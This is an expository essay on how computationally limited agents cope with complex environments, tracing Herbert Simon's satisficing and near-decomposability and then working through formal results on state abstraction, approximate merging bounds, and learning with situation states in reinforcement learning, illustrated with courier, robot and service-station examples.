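# Abstraction and Hierarchical Planning: How Agents with Limited Computation Cope with Complex Environments

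## Simon's argument and the reply from abstraction

In the study of decision-making, abstraction means treating different situations as if they were the same, so that there are fewer cases to think about. Hierarchical planning applies this idea to plans by deciding on the large steps first and working out the small ones later, often only when the planner reaches them. People do both all the time. The essay *Hierarchical planning* gives the example of buying groceries, where no shopper makes separate plans in advance for finding the peanut butter on the second shelf or the third. Computer scientists build the same shortcuts into planning programs and learning systems because no machine can examine every possible course of action.

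A planner that ignores most of the world might lose almost nothing by it, or it might produce plans that work but are far from the best available. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), the American economist and AI pioneer who coined the term "bounded rationality", held that real organisms do well enough but do not, in general, optimize. His reasons also apply to machines, and they suggest that faster computers may not bring them much closer to optimizing.

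### Satisficing, the ant and the scissors

The economics that Simon learned as a student described a decision-maker who knows every alternative, can compute the consequences of each, and ranks those consequences on one consistent scale. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced his doubts about this account to fieldwork in Milwaukee in 1934–5. Two agencies ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the program's purpose, but they constantly quarrelled over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to the economics Simon had learned, they should have shifted funds until an extra dollar produced the same benefit in either use. Simon concluded that they couldn't do this because nobody had a way to measure that benefit.

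In two papers of 1955 and 1956, Simon proposed an alternative, which he called satisficing. An agent looks for options one at a time and takes the first that meets its aspiration level, the standard it sets for an acceptable option. With experience, the agent raises this standard where good options are plentiful and lowers it where they are scarce. Simon granted that in the long run, a satisficer that adjusts its standard might make the same choices as an optimizer that accounts for the time and effort of searching.

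In his 1956 paper, Simon asked how little machinery an organism needs to stay alive. Miłkowski (2017), in *Situatedness and Embodiment of Computational Systems*, describes the first model as a creature that needs only food and lives on an almost bare plain with scattered heaps of it. The creature sees a small circle around itself and doesn't compute a best path. It wanders at random until a heap comes into view, then walks over and eats. It can rest if a meal provides more energy than the average search for food uses. The creature in the second model also needs water, which requires little more than a simple order of priority among needs, and it doesn't compute a best path either.

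Simon's best-known illustration is an ant on a beach, from *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. The ant angles up a steep dunelet, detours around a pebble, and leaves a track that looks complicated when drawn on paper. Simon argued that the complexity comes from the beach, because a few rules such as "climb steep slopes obliquely" would produce much the same track. He added that the ant deals with obstacles only as it meets them and is easily trapped into deep detours. The ant therefore gets home, but by a route far from the shortest.

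In 1990 Simon described rational behavior as the work of a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task environment as one blade and the actor's computing capabilities as the other. In *A double-edged metaphor*, Enrico Petracca finds that Simon used the image flexibly enough to yield three versions of bounded rationality, one adaptive, one driven by cognitive limits and one driven by the environment. The choice of version affects what one should expect from better computers. If cognitive limits alone explain the gap between actual and optimal behavior, more computing power should close it, but it may not if the gap also depends on the environment.

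### A courier, two roads and a lamp

We can introduce the vocabulary for this dispute with a small example. A courier starts each morning at a depot with one parcel. The bridge road takes two steps when the bridge is open and six when it is closed, because the courier then has to turn back. The ring road always takes four steps. A lamp at the depot shows whether the bridge is open.

A *state* is a situation described fully enough to determine what can follow from each action. The courier starts in one of two states, bridge open or bridge closed. The *actions* are the two roads, and a *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Delivery earns a reward of 100, but the courier *discounts* later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives after *t* steps by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is 0.9. The *value* of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards.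 The bridge road is therefore worth 81 when the bridge is open (100 × 0.9²) and 53.1 when it is closed (100 × 0.9⁶), while the ring road is always worth 65.6.

Suppose that in summer the bridge is open four mornings in five. The best policy consults the lamp and obtains 0.8 × 81 + 0.2 × 65.6 = 77.9. A simpler courier has a model without the lamp, so it treats the two states as one. In that model the bridge road is worth 0.8 × 81 + 0.2 × 53.1 = 75.4, more than the ring road, so the courier takes the bridge every day. Its *regret*, the reward it forgoes compared with a stated reference policy (here the best one), is 2.5. With a margin epsilon of 5, this courier is *near-maximizing*, meaning that it obtains a value within epsilon of the best any policy could obtain in the real environment.

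In winter the bridge is open only one morning in five, but the simple courier's model still puts the chance at four in five. The courier makes the same choice, which is still the best according to its model. The real value of that choice drops to 58.7, compared with 68.7 for a courier that reads the lamp. The simple courier is therefore *maximizing in the model* all year, but it comes close to maximizing in the environment only in summer.

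A satisficer with a standard of 60 might consider the ring road first, accept it at 65.6 and never think about the bridge. Its regret is 12.3 in summer. In winter its regret is 3.1, lower than the model-maximizer's 10.

Simon wrote in 1978 that decision-makers can look for the optimum of a simplified world or for a satisfactory choice in a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. His example of the first approach came from his own work on factories that hold stock to smooth production. If one assumes that all costs are quadratic, the best decision rule is linear and needs only the expected value of future sales, not their spread. This rule is optimal in the assumed world but at best satisfactory in the real one. Simon called both approaches satisficing, but they deserve separate names because an agent using the first looks for the best plan its model offers, while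 an agent using the second stops when it finds something good enough.

AI risk researchers disagree over whether trained AI systems will maximize or satisfice. A system that keeps pursuing more of a badly specified goal looks more dangerous than one that stops when the result is good enough. If abstraction lets agents with limited computation come close to maximizing, then the complexity of the world is no reason to expect capable systems to satisfice.

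### If the tasks grow harder too

The scissors suggest that how far an agent falls short of the optimum depends on its computing power relative to the difficulty of its tasks. As computing power gets cheaper, people give the agent harder tasks, and the environment also gets harder, partly because it contains other agents with the same new computers. The shortfall may therefore stay the same. Faster hardware helps brute-force search only a little, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With thirty options at each step, a machine a thousand times faster can search about two steps further ahead.

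The part about rivals fits Simon's own view of evolution. Collins, in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes him as saying that natural selection predicts only that survivors are fit enough, meaning fitter than the competitors they beat. This standard rises whenever the competitors improve.

Still, more computation can bring an agent closer to the optimum on a task that stays fixed. Simon reported a case of real improvement, saying there was some agreement that American firms had cut their average inventories significantly after they introduced formal procedures for deciding when and how much to reorder. His argument rules out only the general conclusion that faster machines will come close to maximizing on whatever they are asked to do.

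The modern form of Simon's argument is the "big world hypothesis" of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024), that the environment always exceeds what the agent can represent. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) explain in *The World Is Bigger!* that such an agent may never be able to learn the best policy, and does better to keep revising an approximation as new experience comes in. According to *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), the world looks complex and constantly changing to such an agent, so it faces a trade-off between taking in new information and discarding old information. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency* that an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through the consequences of every possible course of action. An agent that is part of its environment cannot do either in a straightforward way. An exact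 model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, as big as the agent itself.

Earlier formal versions of the hypothesis explicitly capped the agent's memory or computation, and a bigger computer lifts such a cap. Lewandowski and colleagues instead treat the environment as an unbounded computation and the agent as one finite part of it, much like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell's next color depends on the cell and its eight neighbors. They prove that such an agent is in the same position as one acting in a world with infinitely many states and seeing only part of the current state, so making the agent bigger does not remove its limits.

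They also conclude that any such agent that stops learning does worse than it could, but this depends on their measure of performance, *interactivity*. It favors behavior that becomes more and more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past experience, so an agent that settles into a routine scores badly almost by definition. A courier who wants parcels delivered has no such reason to keep changing its behavior. The formal result therefore supports the claim that the agent is always smaller than its world, but it doesn't show that a smaller agent must do badly by an ordinary standard of reward. The reply from abstraction depends on this limitation.

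### The reply in three premises

The reply accepts that the world is big and denies that an agent has to deal with all of it. Simon would have agreed with that much. He and Alonso Vera wrote, in a line that Miłkowski quotes, that no organism "ever deals with the real-world situation in its full complexity". The reply goes further and says that an agent can leave most of the complexity out and still come close to the optimum:

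1. **Few features matter.** Good action depends on few features of the world, and an agent that ignores the rest loses less than epsilon. Theorems about merging states test this premise, and so do results on how much an agent must know to act nearly optimally. For long horizons it also requires that coarse descriptions still predict something about the far future.
2. **The agent can afford to find them.** The cost of discovering those features is one that a limited agent can pay. The evidence lies in proofs about how hard it is to compute a good abstraction, and in the record of neural networks that have to learn their own hierarchies.
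3. **The plans survive contact with the world.** An agent can carry out, in the real environment, the plans it made with those features. Multi-step actions and subgoals depend on this premise, as do language-model agents that hand parts of a task to one another. Planning itself puts it under strain, because a search for the best-looking plan tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic.

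If all three hold, near-maximizing behavior returns, even for an agent far smaller than its world.

The inference is incomplete, because a problem with few relevant features can still be too hard to solve. A chess position consists of at most thirty-two pieces on sixty-four squares, all visible to every player, yet no person or machine can compute perfect play from the opening position. Planning with the chosen features must also take little computation, which merging states does not guarantee by itself. Multi-step actions and subgoals are meant to help by reducing the number of decisions between the start and the goal.

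The most familiar evidence for the reply is that people seem to plan this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, states in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that people handle long horizons by planning at several levels of abstraction. He has also treated this ability as one that machines lacked. In the getAbstract interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he named four breakthroughs that AI still needed and picked reasoning and planning over long time scales as the most important. His example of an impressive system was AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, so his assessment of machines is old. His point about people is sound but limited. People in the world Simon described also bought houses and finished degrees, and he took them to be satisficing. The fact that people complete long plans is evidence that abstract plans can be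 carried out, but we can learn little from it about how far those plans are from the best ones.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Much of the case that few features matter comes from Simon himself. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex systems are very often hierarchies of subsystems that contain further subsystems, down to some elementary level. For example, cells form tissues, which form organs, and families form villages.

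Simon illustrated his argument with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption as each part is added, Tempus completes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora completes a unit in about nine of every ten (0.99¹⁰). Simon estimated that Tempus would need about four thousand times as long per watch. (Calculating the expected number of parts each man places per watch gives a ratio nearer two thousand, which barely weakens the argument.) The moral is that complex things that arise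 from simple ones in a disruptive world will mostly be those with stable intermediate forms.

If that is right, an agent can expect to find structure it can exploit in its surroundings. Simon had in mind *near-decomposability*, in which the interactions within each part of a system are strong and those between parts are weak, though not zero. *Complex systems* (2011) sets out the two propositions he drew from this: each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

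Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* notes that Simon's worked example was heat flowing through an insulated building. The building might have ten rooms separated by thick walls, each divided into ten cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room soon reach a common temperature, while the rooms even out much more slowly. A forecast of next week's temperatures can therefore use ten room averages instead of the hundred cubicle temperatures and lose very little accuracy. Using the averages is a state abstraction justified by the physics of the building.

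The rest of the world may not resemble the building. *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)* cautions that important complex systems without a hierarchy, if there are any, may largely escape our observation and understanding. This weakens the evidence from cells and villages, because we would notice hierarchic systems first whether or not most complex systems were hierarchic. Some things certainly have no useful parts. A combination lock, for example, gives no sign that the first three digits are right, so an agent can't work out the combination one digit at a time.

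*Simon on complexity* (2013) raises a different objection, that the 1962 paper leaves out nonlinear causes. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference can greatly change the outcome, so a weak link between two parts may not stay unimportant for long. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman base their doubts about the value of long-term planning by AI on this kind of unpredictability. How damaging the objection is depends on what the planner needs to predict. Chaos may prevent a useful forecast of the weather on a particular day next month but still allow one of the season's average.

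An abstraction that predicts a system well can still omit information an agent needs to act well in it, and near-decomposability only partly solves this problem. The lamp at the courier's depot signals when the bridge is closed, but it has no influence on the bridge or the traffic. A physicist modeling the roads would be right to leave it out, but a courier who leaves it out takes the wrong road whenever the bridge is closed. A *leak* is a case like this, in which a detail the abstraction omits changes which action is best. Weak interactions make leaks less likely but don't rule them out.

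Simon also contributed the idea of subgoals to the reply. One of the procedures he listed for making hopeless decision problems manageable was to replace abstract, global goals with tangible subgoals whose achievement people can observe and measure. He had seen in Milwaukee that this can have a drawback. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a physical facility that brought greenery to the city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children play with adult help. Each pursued a sensible subgoal, but nobody could say what mix of the two would best serve their shared goal. Later, Simon and his colleague Dearborn studied how business executives interpreted a case study of a company. Sales and accounting executives mostly identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives mostly identified a problem of internal organization. They had all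 simplified the same case, and what they kept depended largely on where they had worked.

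## Merging situations that call for the same action

It is hard to tell which executives in Dearborn and Simon's study left out something important, but such questions have exact answers when a problem has explicit states, actions and rewards. A *state abstraction* is a map that treats several states as one for choosing actions, and theorems bound how much value an agent can lose by using it.

### From 51,200 states to 50

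A delivery robot might work in a building with 25 locations and have a battery that is either low or full. It might also sense ten yes/no features, such as whether a particular window is open, that have no effect on its movements, battery or rewards. The robot could then be in any of 25 × 2 × 2¹⁰ = 51,200 states, and one more irrelevant feature would double the number. Researchers call a problem like this a Markov decision process (MDP), which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) explains that large MDPs are a problem even though good algorithms exist, because the time these algorithms need grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features.

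Abstraction makes the problem smaller in four steps. The first is to choose a *map* that assigns each state to a merged state. An obvious map keeps the robot's location and battery and ignores the ten features, so each of the 50 merged states contains 1,024 of the original states.

The map then defines a smaller problem, in which each merged state's rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over the states inside it. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, allows any weights that add up to one within each merged state. The choice of weights makes no difference here, because the 1,024 states in each group behave identically.

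Next, a planner solves the smaller problem. The standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess at the value of each state. It replaces each guess with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action offers, and repeats this until the values stop changing. A pass over 50 states takes about a thousandth as much computation as a pass over 51,200.

Finally, the robot *applies the policy* in the building. It observes its full situation, looks up the merged state and takes the action that the solution assigns to that state. We judge the abstraction by the value this policy obtains in the original problem. Here the policy obtains the best possible value, so dropping the ten features does not reduce the value the robot can obtain.

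Dropping the battery as well would leave only 25 states. Suppose the robot is in a corridor, with the delivery point four steps to the east and a charger at a dead end one step to the west. A delivery earns 100 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A full battery lasts for the whole trip, but with a low battery the robot has a one in four chance of stopping for good at each step. The charger fills the battery as soon as the robot arrives. The table gives the *optimal action values*, meaning what each action is worth if the robot acts optimally afterwards.

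| Battery | Step east, toward the delivery point | Step west, to the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 65.6 | 53.1 |
| Low | 20.8 | 39.9 |

The robot should go east with a full battery and west with a low one. If it ignores its battery, it has to go the same way from this spot every time. If it always goes west, it reaches the charger, comes back and turns west again, forever. It can deliver a parcel only if it always goes east, which lowers its value by 19.1 whenever the battery is low. This is a leak, like the courier's missing lamp. More computing power cannot fix it, because no policy on the 25 merged states makes the robot charge first and then deliver.

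The *distortion* of an abstraction is how much optimal action values differ among the states it merges. It is zero for the map that drops the ten features. It is at least 44.8 for the map that also drops the battery, because a step east is worth 65.6 in one merged state and 20.8 in another.

### What merged states must have in common

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five kinds of state abstraction by what merged states must share. The table lists them from strictest to loosest. A map that meets one condition also meets all those below it, so the looser conditions allow smaller problems. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarizes the consequences for planning and learning. Q-learning, in the last column, estimates action values from experience instead of computing them from a model.

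| Merged states must share | Best policy of the smaller problem, carried back | Q-learning on merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (*bisimulation*) | Optimal | Finds an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Finds an optimal policy |
| The optimal value of every action | Optimal | Finds an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Estimates may never settle, but the top-rated action is optimal |
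| The best action alone | Sometimes worse than optimal | Can settle on a worse policy |

Under bisimulation, two states may merge only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each merged state with the same probability. The robot's 50-state map qualifies because it leaves out only details that affect neither rewards nor which merged state comes next. The smaller model therefore gives the correct value of any policy that treats merged states alike, including bad policies. But few states in a realistic problem are similar enough to merge.

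Merging by optimal action values gives up some of this predictive accuracy. Abel describes a wide hallway with the exit at the far end, in which the agent merges the squares of a single row. A step forward from that row leads to different squares depending on the agent's position in the row, so the smaller model cannot predict the next square correctly. The agent loses no reward, because every square in the next row is equally far from the exit. But the model is reliable only for an agent that acts optimally from then on. If the agent tended to get stuck at squares along the left wall, the merged squares would differ in value and the model would not represent the difference.

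Walsh and colleagues use a grid world to show how much more of the state an agent can drop if it keeps only the best action and its value. Each state consists of two coordinates, a color and a counter. Two of the actions change the color or the counter, which always reduces reward and never helps. The penalty for changing the color depends on the current color, so a map that preserves every optimal action value has to keep track of the color. A map that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both the color and the counter, so the size of the smaller problem doesn't depend on the number of colors.

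In the same world, the best action depends on only one of the coordinates. Keeping only that coordinate gives the smallest problem, but planning with it produces a bad policy, even though all the states in each group have the same best action.

Merging states that call for the same action can make the wrong action look better. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives an example with two states, one poor and one rich. Action A earns 2 in the poor state and 12 in the rich one, while action B earns 0 and 6 (the paper's rewards, multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions). The agent cares only about its next reward, so A is the right choice in both states. However, A always leads to the poor state, while B leads to either state with equal probability. Suppose we merge the two states and weight each by how often the agent is in it. An agent that always takes A is always in the poor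 state and earns 2 per step. An agent that always takes B is in the rich state half the time and earns 3 per step on average, so B looks better in the merged model.

Statisticians know this pattern as Simpson's paradox. The agent can still follow the correct policy, "always take A", after the merger, but averaging makes another action look better. Hutter found similar examples for every discount factor. His weights depend on the action, but using the same weights for every action doesn't solve the problem in general, because the theorem of Li and colleagues covers that case. An abstraction therefore has to preserve something about how good the best action is, as well as which action it is.

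### When situations are only nearly alike

Exact agreement between states is rare. When Abel and colleagues generated a random problem with 100 states, no two of them had the same optimal action values, so exact merging achieved nothing. They therefore studied maps that merge states whose optimal action values differ by at most δ for every action, so that δ is a limit on the distortion. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, the value that the agent loses is at most

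2δ / (1 − γ)².

With γ at 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If δ is 0.01, the loss is at most 2.

The proof has three stages, which explain why the bound grows with the planning horizon:

1. **The model misjudges actions.** Averaging over a merged state can shift the value of an action by up to δ. The same thing can happen at the next step and every step after it, with later errors discounted. The total error is at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ), or 0.1 in the example.
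2. **The agent picks the wrong action.** The model may overrate one action by this amount and underrate the truly best one by the same amount. A single choice can therefore cost 2δ/(1 − γ), or 0.2.
3. **The agent keeps choosing.** It can make a mistake of this size at every step. Adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − γ once more and gives 2.

1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, this horizon grows from 10 steps to 100. The highest possible value also grows tenfold, from 10 to 100, but the bound on the loss grows a hundredfold, from 2 to 200. The bound then exceeds the highest possible value, so it no longer guarantees anything. To keep the same guarantee as a share of the highest possible value, the agent would have to use a tolerance one-tenth as large when merging situations.

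The guarantee is much weaker for approximate bisimulation. Suppose that merged states may differ by δ in their rewards and in their probability of moving to each merged state. Abel and colleagues' bound is then

2δ(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of original states. For the robot's 51,200 states and γ = 0.9, a guaranteed loss of at most 1 would require δ to be about one hundred-millionth. The bound is so large because it allows for small differences in the probability of reaching every state in the building, and these add up. A real robot can reach only a few neighboring locations in one step, so its actual loss would usually be far smaller.

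Abel and colleagues also studied two ways of merging states whose actions have similar relative values, even if the absolute values differ somewhat. The bounds for both have the same squared term, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of actions and again with the horizon.

These worst-case bounds can be far above the true loss. If we divide the robot's rewards by 100 to fit the theorem, dropping the battery from the state has a distortion of at least 0.45. The bound is then about 90, although the highest possible value is 10 and the actual loss in the corridor is 0.19.

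Abel and colleagues tested merging by optimal action values on five small problems, with γ at 0.95. The easiest was a grid ten squares high and four wide, where up is always the best move. Squares in the same row have equal values, so exact merging reduces the 40 states to 10 with no loss. Loosening the criterion for merging caused no loss in a ten-state chain and very little in a grid with hidden mines.

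The other two problems allowed less merging before performance fell. In the random problem, the agent's value declined smoothly as merging left fewer states, since many different policies are nearly optimal there. In a taxi problem with 626 states, merging with δ between 0.02 and 0.025 made the problem smaller without reducing performance, but looser merging caused a sharp drop. The taxi earns a reward only for delivering its passengers, so it earns nothing once merging removes a distinction it needs to deliver them.

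With γ at 0.95, the bound guarantees nothing once δ reaches 0.025, yet Abel and colleagues merged states with δ as high as 0.5. The good results at such values therefore reflect the structure of these particular tasks, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them elsewhere. Because Abel and colleagues built each abstraction by solving the full problem first and then grouping states with similar values, their experiments show how much states can be merged before performance suffers, but not that merging would save an agent any work.

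### A small description of any environment

The bounds so far start from a given map and limit how much reward an agent can lose by using it. Hutter asked how many merged states an agent needs if it can use the best possible map. His answer covers every environment with finitely many actions and bounded rewards, including those that are not MDPs. What happens next may depend on the agent's entire *history*, meaning all its observations, rewards and actions so far, so the map assigns histories, rather than states, to merged states.

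Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let |A| be the number of actions, and let ε be the margin that counts as near-maximizing. (Hutter writes it ε′.) For every environment, there is a map to at most

(3 / (ε(1 − γ)³))^|A|

merged states, and an MDP on those states, such that the best policy of that MDP is within ε of optimal in the real environment. The size of the environment does not appear in the formula.

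To build the map, the proof lists the optimal value of every action for each history and rounds each value down to a fixed grid. Histories with the same list of rounded values go into the same merged state. Hutter proved the same loss bound as Abel and colleagues, 2δ/(1 − γ)², for arbitrary environments, so a grid with spacing δ = ε(1 − γ)²/2 keeps the loss to at most ε. The remaining step is to count the possible lists.

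With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, values run from 0 to 10 and the grid spacing is 0.005, which gives about 2,000 levels for each action. The formula rounds this up to 3,000. The number of merged states is then at most 3,000² = 9 million with two actions, and 3,000¹⁰, or about 6 × 10³⁴, with ten. A longer horizon also raises the limit. If γ rises to 0.99 and the margin stays at a tenth of the highest possible value, the limit for two actions grows from 9 million to 90 billion.

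Situations can be merged even when the resulting state is not enough to predict how likely each next state is. Hutter gives an example with two situations that have exactly the same value. One gives a small reward and then leads to a better situation half the time, while the other gives no reward but always leads there. An agent that knows only that it is in one of the two cannot tell how likely the better situation is to come next. It can still merge them safely, because the MDP in the theorem only has to yield good choices.

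The theorem supports, at least in principle, the premise that few features matter. However large the world is, an agent with two actions needs to distinguish at most 9 million situations to come within a tenth of the highest possible value at this horizon. But that is more than the 51,200 states the robot started with, so the theorem is useful only for much larger environments. With ten actions, the limit rises to more situations than any computer could store.

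The number of actions matters so much because the map records a rounded value for each one. Hutter considered recording only the best action and its value, which would make the number of merged states grow in proportion to the number of actions. He proved that this works when the values agree exactly, but left the approximate case open.

Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, found another way around the problem. Their agent chooses an action by making a series of yes/no decisions. Four such decisions are enough to pick one of ten actions, since they can distinguish up to sixteen. Each decision has only two options, so the exponent in Hutter's formula falls from ten to two. In exchange, the agent has to plan over four times as many decisions, with less discounting between them. Majeed and Hutter proved that a nearly optimal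 policy for the yes/no version is also nearly optimal in the original problem, and that the number of merged states is at most

4⌈1 − γ + log₂|A|⌉⁶ / (γ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶),

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For ten actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 as before, this is about 20 billion instead of 6 × 10³⁴. The number of states now depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. Majeed and Hutter caution that the limit is still huge for any reasonable γ and ε.

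The main weakness of Hutter's theorem, as he pointed out, is that the map depends on the optimal action values, and an agent that knew those would already know what to do. The theorem shows that a small description of the environment exists, but not that an agent can find it. For example, chess positions could be sorted by their best move into at most a few thousand groups, but nobody knows the best move in every position.

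The agent may also need far more memory to apply the map than to store its result. A number between one and 9 million fits into 24 bits, so the agent can easily record which merged state it is in. But the map takes the whole history as its input, and because merged states need not predict one another, the agent may be unable to work out its next merged state from the current one and its latest observation.

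Hutter argued that his theorem becomes relevant to practice if an agent starts with a large collection of candidate maps and can recognize a good one. He suggested comparing a coarse map with a finer one. If both lead to the same values and the same policy, the agent can keep the coarse map, whether or not its merged states can be used to predict one another. In 2014, no algorithm did this with guarantees from limited experience. The agent also cannot judge a map just by solving the smaller problem, because the planner can solve that problem exactly even when the map puts every history into a single state.

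## How much an agent must know to act nearly optimally

An agent with a good map still has to learn what to do in each merged situation. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) showed that a very simple agent can learn this in a time that does not depend on the number of states in the world. How much reward it loses in the long run depends on the quality of the map. This result is the strongest theoretical support for the reply to Simon.

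The guarantee covers an agent with a single reward function. An agent that pursues many goals may have to know much more, and theorems from 2025 and 2026 set a lower limit on how much.

### A simple agent in a complex world

Dong and colleagues study an agent that receives an endless stream of observations. Each observation may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the world never resets. Since the agent has too little memory to store its history, it keeps a *situation state* that summarizes its current circumstances. It computes the next situation state from the current one, the latest action and the latest observation, using a rule supplied by the designer. The agent also keeps a clock and a table. For each action in each situation state, the table holds an estimated value and a count of how often the agent has tried that action in that state.

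It learns by an optimistic form of Q-learning:

1. It starts by giving every action the highest possible value.
2. At each step, it takes the action with the highest estimate in its current situation state.
3. It moves that estimate toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation state. It also adds a bonus that shrinks as the count rises, so actions it has rarely tried continue to look attractive.
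4. As it gains experience, it raises the discount factor and plans further ahead. Its horizon grows with the fifth root of time, to about 10 steps after 100,000 steps of experience and 100 steps after ten billion.

The situation state merges all the histories that lead to it. Let Δ be the largest distortion this causes over all sufficiently long planning horizons. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's average reward per step eventually comes within 4Δ of the best that any policy could obtain. The best policy that relies only on the situation state loses at most Δ, and the learning rule adds at most 3Δ to that loss.

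No learning rule could do much better in the worst case, because in some environments every policy that relies on the situation state loses at least Δ per step. The result also improves on the earlier bounds for long horizons. The earlier limit of 2δ/(1 − γ)² on lost value is equivalent to 2δ/(1 − γ) per step, or 200δ for a horizon of 100 steps. Dong and colleagues show that some standard ways of planning with merged situations can actually lose an amount that grows with the time scale of the problem.

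The learning time depends on the number of situation states and actions, and on the *averaging time* of the best policy that uses them. The averaging time is roughly how long an agent must follow that policy before the average reward stabilizes.

Their example is a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free and has a 50% chance of finishing at each step, while fast service costs $0.50 and always finishes in one step. The situation state records only whether a customer is present. The station also has a reputation that the agent cannot observe. New customers become much rarer if any of the last twelve waited more than one step. Always serving fast earns an average of $0.50 per step, the highest possible, while always serving slowly earns about $0.09.

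Dong and colleagues compared their Q-learning agent with two simpler ones. One measured how often customers arrived under slow service and assumed that this rate was fixed, so it didn't pay for faster service. The other occasionally tried fast service, but this barely improved a reputation that depends on twelve customers in a row, so it stayed slow as well. The Q-learning agent eventually learned that fast service was more profitable, even though its state didn't include the reputation.

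The theorem doesn't explain this success. After a slow service, the station has to serve twelve customers quickly to restore its reputation, and they arrive about ten steps apart. Over those 120 steps it earns roughly $6 instead of the $60 it would earn with a good reputation. The situation state merges histories with good and bad reputations, so the distortion is about 54. With that distortion, the theorem allows a loss of more than $200 per step in a business that can average at most $0.50. The best policy on this state loses nothing, because fast service is best in the long run whatever the reputation. Distortion includes every difference in value among merged histories, even differences that don't change which action is best.

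The guarantee also requires a policy's average reward to settle to the same level after any history, which excludes worlds with irreversible mistakes. If a robot can drain its battery and stop for good, no policy that normally earns a reward has a finite averaging time, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Even when the theorem applies, learning can be very slow. Dong and colleagues tuned the schedules used by the successful agent in the service-station simulation. The version covered by the proof improved only after a very long time, and they acknowledge that bounds of this kind seldom predict real performance. Their agent also cannot change its map, so if the designer's rule discards something important, the agent cannot recover it through experience.

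### Models that only need to get the values right

An agent can learn the value of each action without predicting what will happen next. An agent that plans ahead needs a world model, but the model can be wrong about many things without affecting the plan. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) identifies which errors are harmless.

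Planning methods such as value iteration rely on repeated *Bellman updates*, which add an action's immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states it might lead to. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every update that uses a policy and a value function from those sets.

Suppose a robot's step leads with equal probability to a room worth 4 or a room worth 8, but its model wrongly predicts that the step always leads to a third room, worth 6. The average is 6 either way, so the error has no effect on planning. Now suppose the robot takes on a second job, for which the three rooms are worth 5, 1 and 9 respectively. The step is now worth 3 on average, but the model's prediction gives it a value of 9, so a model that was good enough for the first job is badly wrong for this one.

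In general, fewer models are value equivalent to the real environment as the sets of policies and value functions grow. If the sets include every policy and every function, only the true model remains. Grimm and colleagues also calculated how quickly the choice narrows. When the policies cover every action and there are *k* linearly independent value functions, the number of transition probabilities that the model can still vary is at most

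|S| × |A| × (|S| − k),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For a robot with 50 states and four actions, this is 5,000 when *k* is 25 and zero when *k* is 50.

This freedom is useful to an agent with a narrow task. Grimm and colleagues tested it on three small problems: navigating four connected rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained models of limited capacity in two ways, using the same randomly collected experience. Conventional training favors the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, while the alternative favors the model with the most accurate Bellman updates. Policies planned with the second kind of model usually earned more reward, and in the rooms and catching tasks the advantage was largest when capacity was most limited. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that conventional training ignores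 what the model is for, so it may use capacity on irrelevant details.

To benefit from this, the designer has to know which policies and value functions the planner will use. If the agent already merges states into groups, the designer knows that its value functions give all the states in a group the same value. The agent then cannot distinguish two models that agree on the rewards and on the probabilities of moving between groups. Its model therefore doesn't need to predict which state in a group the agent will reach, although a poor grouping can still produce a poor plan.

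### Counting the necessary bits

Value equivalence separates models that are good enough from those that aren't, but it doesn't measure how much an agent has to learn. Suppose a courier with no lamp doesn't know how often the bridge is open. Writing down the exact probability could take infinitely many digits. But the bridge road is better whenever the probability is above about 45%, so one bit is enough to choose the road. Four bits would also give the bridge road's value to within one unit.

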